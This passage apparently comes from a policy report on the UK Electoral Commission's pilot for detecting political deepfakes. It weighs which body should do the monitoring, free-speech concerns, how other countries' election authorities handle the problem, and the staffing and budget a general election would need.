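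Giving the job to Ofcom would bring back some ministerial influence, because ministers appoint its chair and can set priorities for its online safety work. Ofcom has more people. Its chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October that online safety had added 450 staff, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026). It also has some relevant experience, since its *Insights for online regulation* (2021) sets out lessons from monitoring political advertising on Facebook and Google under a voluntary code. But most of those 450 staff presumably work on duties that don't cover a lawful fake of a candidate. Ofcom also told MPs in February that the deep expertise on foreign interference lay outside both Ofcom and the platforms, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026).

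Platforms have by far the best data, including view counts and account records that outsiders can't see. But each company sees only its own service, and a clip can move between several in an hour. A platform might also be part of the problem. Rangarajan said in October that the Commission thought it had detected "algorithmic bias" in some social media campaigns. He described a recommendation system that changes without warning at election time and shows users more posts from one political side. He did not name a company or give evidence, so others can't assess the claim. But if such bias is even possible, someone other than the platforms has to monitor them.

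Fact-checkers have no legal power over anyone, so they raise the fewest worries about censorship, but their funding is a weakness. Full Fact depends on individual donors, charitable trusts and other funders, and has received money from Meta and Google, whose services it monitors. A charity can also cut its monitoring when a grant ends, and an election authority could not plan around that.

Full Fact (2026) complained in its annual report that responsibility for elections, online safety and platforms is split among institutions with overlapping or unclear mandates. Putting one body in charge would fix that, but none of the five is good at every part of the work. It would be better for a shared technical service to collect posts and run the detectors, while the Commission decides what to search for, which items count as misleading and what to do about them. The security agencies could tell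 the Commission about suspicious networks, and fact-checkers could test the results.

The Home Office could host such a service only with strict limits, because without them a "sovereign capability" would be a government monitoring unit that the Commission also used. Ministers and their advisers should not be able to add search terms or see flagged posts, and the service should log every search so that a parliamentary committee could check the searches afterwards.

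### The free-expression objection

An AI-generated joke about a party leader is usually lawful, but people may decide not to post one if they know an official body is scanning for political deepfakes. This chilling effect can occur even if the body never requests a deletion. It is hard to measure because nobody can count the posts people chose not to write. No study of the pilot's effect on political speech seems to exist.

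The Online Information Advisory Committee raised a broader version of this worry in its October report. It accepted that disinformation poses real threats, but saw "perhaps even greater threats from overreacting or reacting inappropriately". It argued that a society could eliminate falsehoods only by ceasing to be open, and stressed that freedom of expression includes the right to receive ideas as well as to spread them. So deleting a genuine recording as a fake would wrong both the person who posted it and the voters who never heard it.

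The committee, not Ofcom, is responsible for the report. Its members include Will Moy, who ran Full Fact until 2023, and Jeffrey Howard, a political philosopher who studies online speech, according to Ofcom. The committee acknowledges the danger, citing warnings from the head of MI6 and from an official review that concluded Britain was already experiencing "information warfare". But it objects to vagueness, writing that asking what Ofcom is doing about misinformation is much like asking what it is doing about people making mistakes on the internet.

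Vague definitions matter more when the state does the monitoring. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, calls the official definitions "expansive, and highly subjective" in its evidence to MPs, *Science Innovation and Tech Committee submission on algorithms and misinformation* (2025). It cites its own 2023 investigation, which reported that government units set up to track disinformation had also recorded criticism of the government by MPs, academics and journalists. The government said that it monitored trends and not individuals, but a unit that collects posts to study a trend also collects their writers' names.

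A monitor can also look partisan even when it follows its rules. Suppose people make eight serious fakes attacking one party and two attacking another. An accurate, neutral system would refer all ten, so most of its removal requests would protect the first party. The second party could then accuse the Commission of taking sides. The Commission is especially vulnerable to this accusation because it also investigates and fines parties over their finances, and some politicians have disliked it for years. In 2020 the Conservatives' co-chair, Amanda Milling, said it should be abolished if it could not be reformed.

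The Commission defends the pilot as limited, because it looked for a narrow class of material, a person reviewed every flag, and the Commission had no power to remove posts. In November 2025 it described the tool as a way to help parties and campaigners respond to deepfakes, according to Beyond the Vote (2025), a more modest aim than policing what people say. Rangarajan also told the Speaker's Committee in March that a human wrote anything that left the Commission's building.

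The narrow scope is the best part of this defence, and for false claims about voting it meets the advisory committee's demand for a clearly defined problem. The defence is weaker for fakes of candidates, because the Commission has not published its thresholds for seriousness. Someone who wants to post a satirical clip therefore can't check whether it might be flagged.

Human review protects people from a detector's mistakes but doesn't help those who object to being scanned at all. The Commission has no power to remove posts, which is a real safeguard because platforms can refuse its requests. Even so, a request from a national regulator has influence, and Rangarajan told MPs in January that the Commission was "a trusted flagger" or had other arrangements with the companies. Someone whose post disappears may never learn that the Commission asked for its removal, and has no formal decision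 to appeal.

The Commission could answer much of the objection by publishing more. It could publish its thresholds before a campaign and afterwards list every removal request, with the reason, the platform's response and the party of the person shown. It could do this without naming the people who posted the clips or giving the fakes a new audience.

### Election authorities abroad

Some countries have given their election authorities much stronger powers. Since January 2024, South Korea has banned realistic deepfakes in election campaigning during the 90 days before a vote, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. Its National Election Commission can require websites to delete illegal material. Staff examine a suspect clip themselves, then use detection software, and consult outside experts on difficult cases. The commission reported 129 violations in the first three weeks, compared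 with ten serious items in the whole British pilot, but the two counts measure different things. The Korean ban covers even clips labelled as AI, so the commission does not have to show that anyone was misled. This makes enforcement simpler, but it also means the ban catches a lot of harmless campaigning.

Brazil gives the job to the judges of the Superior Electoral Court, which runs elections and rules on disputes about them. Under rules it adopted in 2022, the court can order platforms to remove false claims about the electoral process within two hours, or one hour around polling day, with fines for every hour of delay. In 2024 it also banned campaign deepfakes made to help or harm a candidate, even with the consent of the person shown. The Glasgow candidate who posted labelled AI videos of himself could have broken that rule. The court is fast and independent of ministers, but critics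 object that the same judges write the rules, order removals and hear the complaints, roles that British law would normally separate.

India relies more on the parties. In October 2025 its election commission told them to label AI-generated campaign material, and the label must cover at least 10% of a picture or the first 10% of an audio clip, according to Storyboard18's *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign* (2025). Parties must also remove misleading AI content from their official accounts within three hours of learning about it. These rules barely cover anonymous accounts or messages forwarded on WhatsApp. The commission, the technology ministry and the parties have all fallen short, according to an essay in Tech Policy Press.

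India also shows what can happen when the monitor is involved in the dispute. *CEC Gyanesh Kumar Urges ECI to Prevent Misinformation* (ANI, 2026) reports that more than 260 media officers from India's election commission attended a conference on misinformation and deepfakes in July 2026, where the chief commissioner warned them about "false narratives" and defended the legality of everything the commission does. The commission was then facing growing criticism over its neutrality and its removal of voters from the electoral roll, according to *Why India's Election Commission Must Answer the Questions It Cannot Dismiss* (Singh, 2026). Opponents in such a dispute won't accept the commission's word on what is false about the voting process. The British Commission can act as the authority on what is true about an election only while most people trust it.

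Nigeria's electoral commission has created an AI division ahead of the country's 2027 elections, whose targets include electoral fraud and deepfakes (Oyeyemi, 2026, *2027*). The division has not yet been through a general election, so there are no results to compare with Britain's.

Moldova has a separate centre for countering disinformation. Its director, Ana Revenco, told the Foreign Affairs Committee that analysts document how fake accounts behave and do not judge the content of posts, because free speech is important. The centre publishes what it can, reports to the National Security Council and shares findings with fact-checkers and platforms. This approach is good at exposing a coordinated network, but would miss a convincing fake from one ordinary account. The centre is also close to the government. Revenco is a former interior minister, and she said that the president had presented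 some of its findings in public. In Britain, a government presenting such findings during an election would look like one side accusing its opponents' supporters.

Rangarajan told the same committee that Sweden and Australia had mostly chosen to coordinate existing bodies instead of building one large agency. Britain has taken a similar route with its Defending Democracy Taskforce, which brings together departments and agencies. He thought this coordination was working well, but a taskforce does not itself scan posts or call candidates outside working hours.

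### What a general election would demand

Romania's experience suggests how much work a general election could bring. Edward Morello said the country's election authority was receiving thousands of reports a day, and that staff handled each one with a two-page form and an internal sign-off.

A British general election has far fewer candidates than the May elections (4,515 stood in 2024), but it attracts much more national attention. Nobody has published a forecast of how many posts a system would need to collect, so the estimate below tries five, ten and thirty times the pilot's total. It assumes:

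- a six-week campaign, as in 2024
- the pilot's rates of one flag per 20,400 posts and one serious case per 15 flags
- half an hour to review each flag, including a second opinion, and three more hours for each serious case
- analysts who work 35 hours a week, with twice as many as the average workload requires, to cope with busy days

| Posts collected | Flags | Serious cases | Hours of review | Analysts needed |
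|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 735 | 50 | About 520 | 5 |
| 30 million | 1,470 | 100 | About 1,030 | 10 |
| 90 million | 4,410 | 300 | About 3,110 | 30 |

On the same assumptions, the pilot needed only about 100 hours of review over roughly nine weeks. Five analysts is also the minimum for keeping one person on duty at all hours, which the three-hour target requires.

The flag rate could affect staffing more than the number of posts does. If lowering the threshold to miss fewer fakes made the software flag ten times as many posts and find twice as many serious cases, the Commission would need about 75 analysts for 30 million posts instead of ten. It therefore can't estimate its staffing properly until it knows how many fakes the pilot missed.

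Analysts might not be the largest cost. Employing ten for three months, including training, would cost £150,000 at £5,000 a month each. Collecting and scoring 30 million posts would cost £300,000 at a penny each and £3 million at ten pence. These prices are illustrative because the Commission has not published what it paid.

Timing is a harder problem than money. The Commission took about three months to go from contracts to scanning in 2026. A prime minister can call a general election with much less notice, and the 2024 campaign was over in six weeks. A system assembled after the announcement would probably not be ready before the vote. This is the best argument for a permanent system, whoever runs it.

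### Funding and future plans

The Commission does not seem to have announced separate funding for another round of monitoring. In July 2025 the MP Jeremy Wright gave Parliament the Electoral Commission's planned budgets from Westminster:

| Financial year | Day-to-day spending |
|---|---|
| 2025–26 | £44.2 million |
| 2026–27 | £47.5 million |
| 2027–28 | £48.0 million |
| 2028–29 | £68.5 million |

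Wright later explained that the Electoral Commission expected the £20.5 million rise in the final year mainly because of a general election. Even £3 million for scanning would fit within that rise, though the Commission has other uses for the money, such as advertising to voters. The government could also call the election earlier, or wait until summer 2029, which falls in the next financial year.

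The budget for 2027–28 looks tighter. Pullinger told the Speaker's Committee on the Electoral Commission in March that the Representation of the People Bill would bring "quite substantial costs" that year if it passed largely unchanged. Nobody gave a figure for the deepfake pilot at that hearing. For comparison, the Commission expected to spend about £1.7 million in total on a new online system for parties' financial returns.

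Rangarajan spoke in October as though the work would continue, saying that "we now at least have a system in place". The next large test is in May 2027, when Scotland, Wales and parts of England elect councillors. Northern Ireland, which the pilot left out, elects its Assembly that same month. If preparations take as long as they did in 2026, the Commission would need to have its contracts signed by about January.
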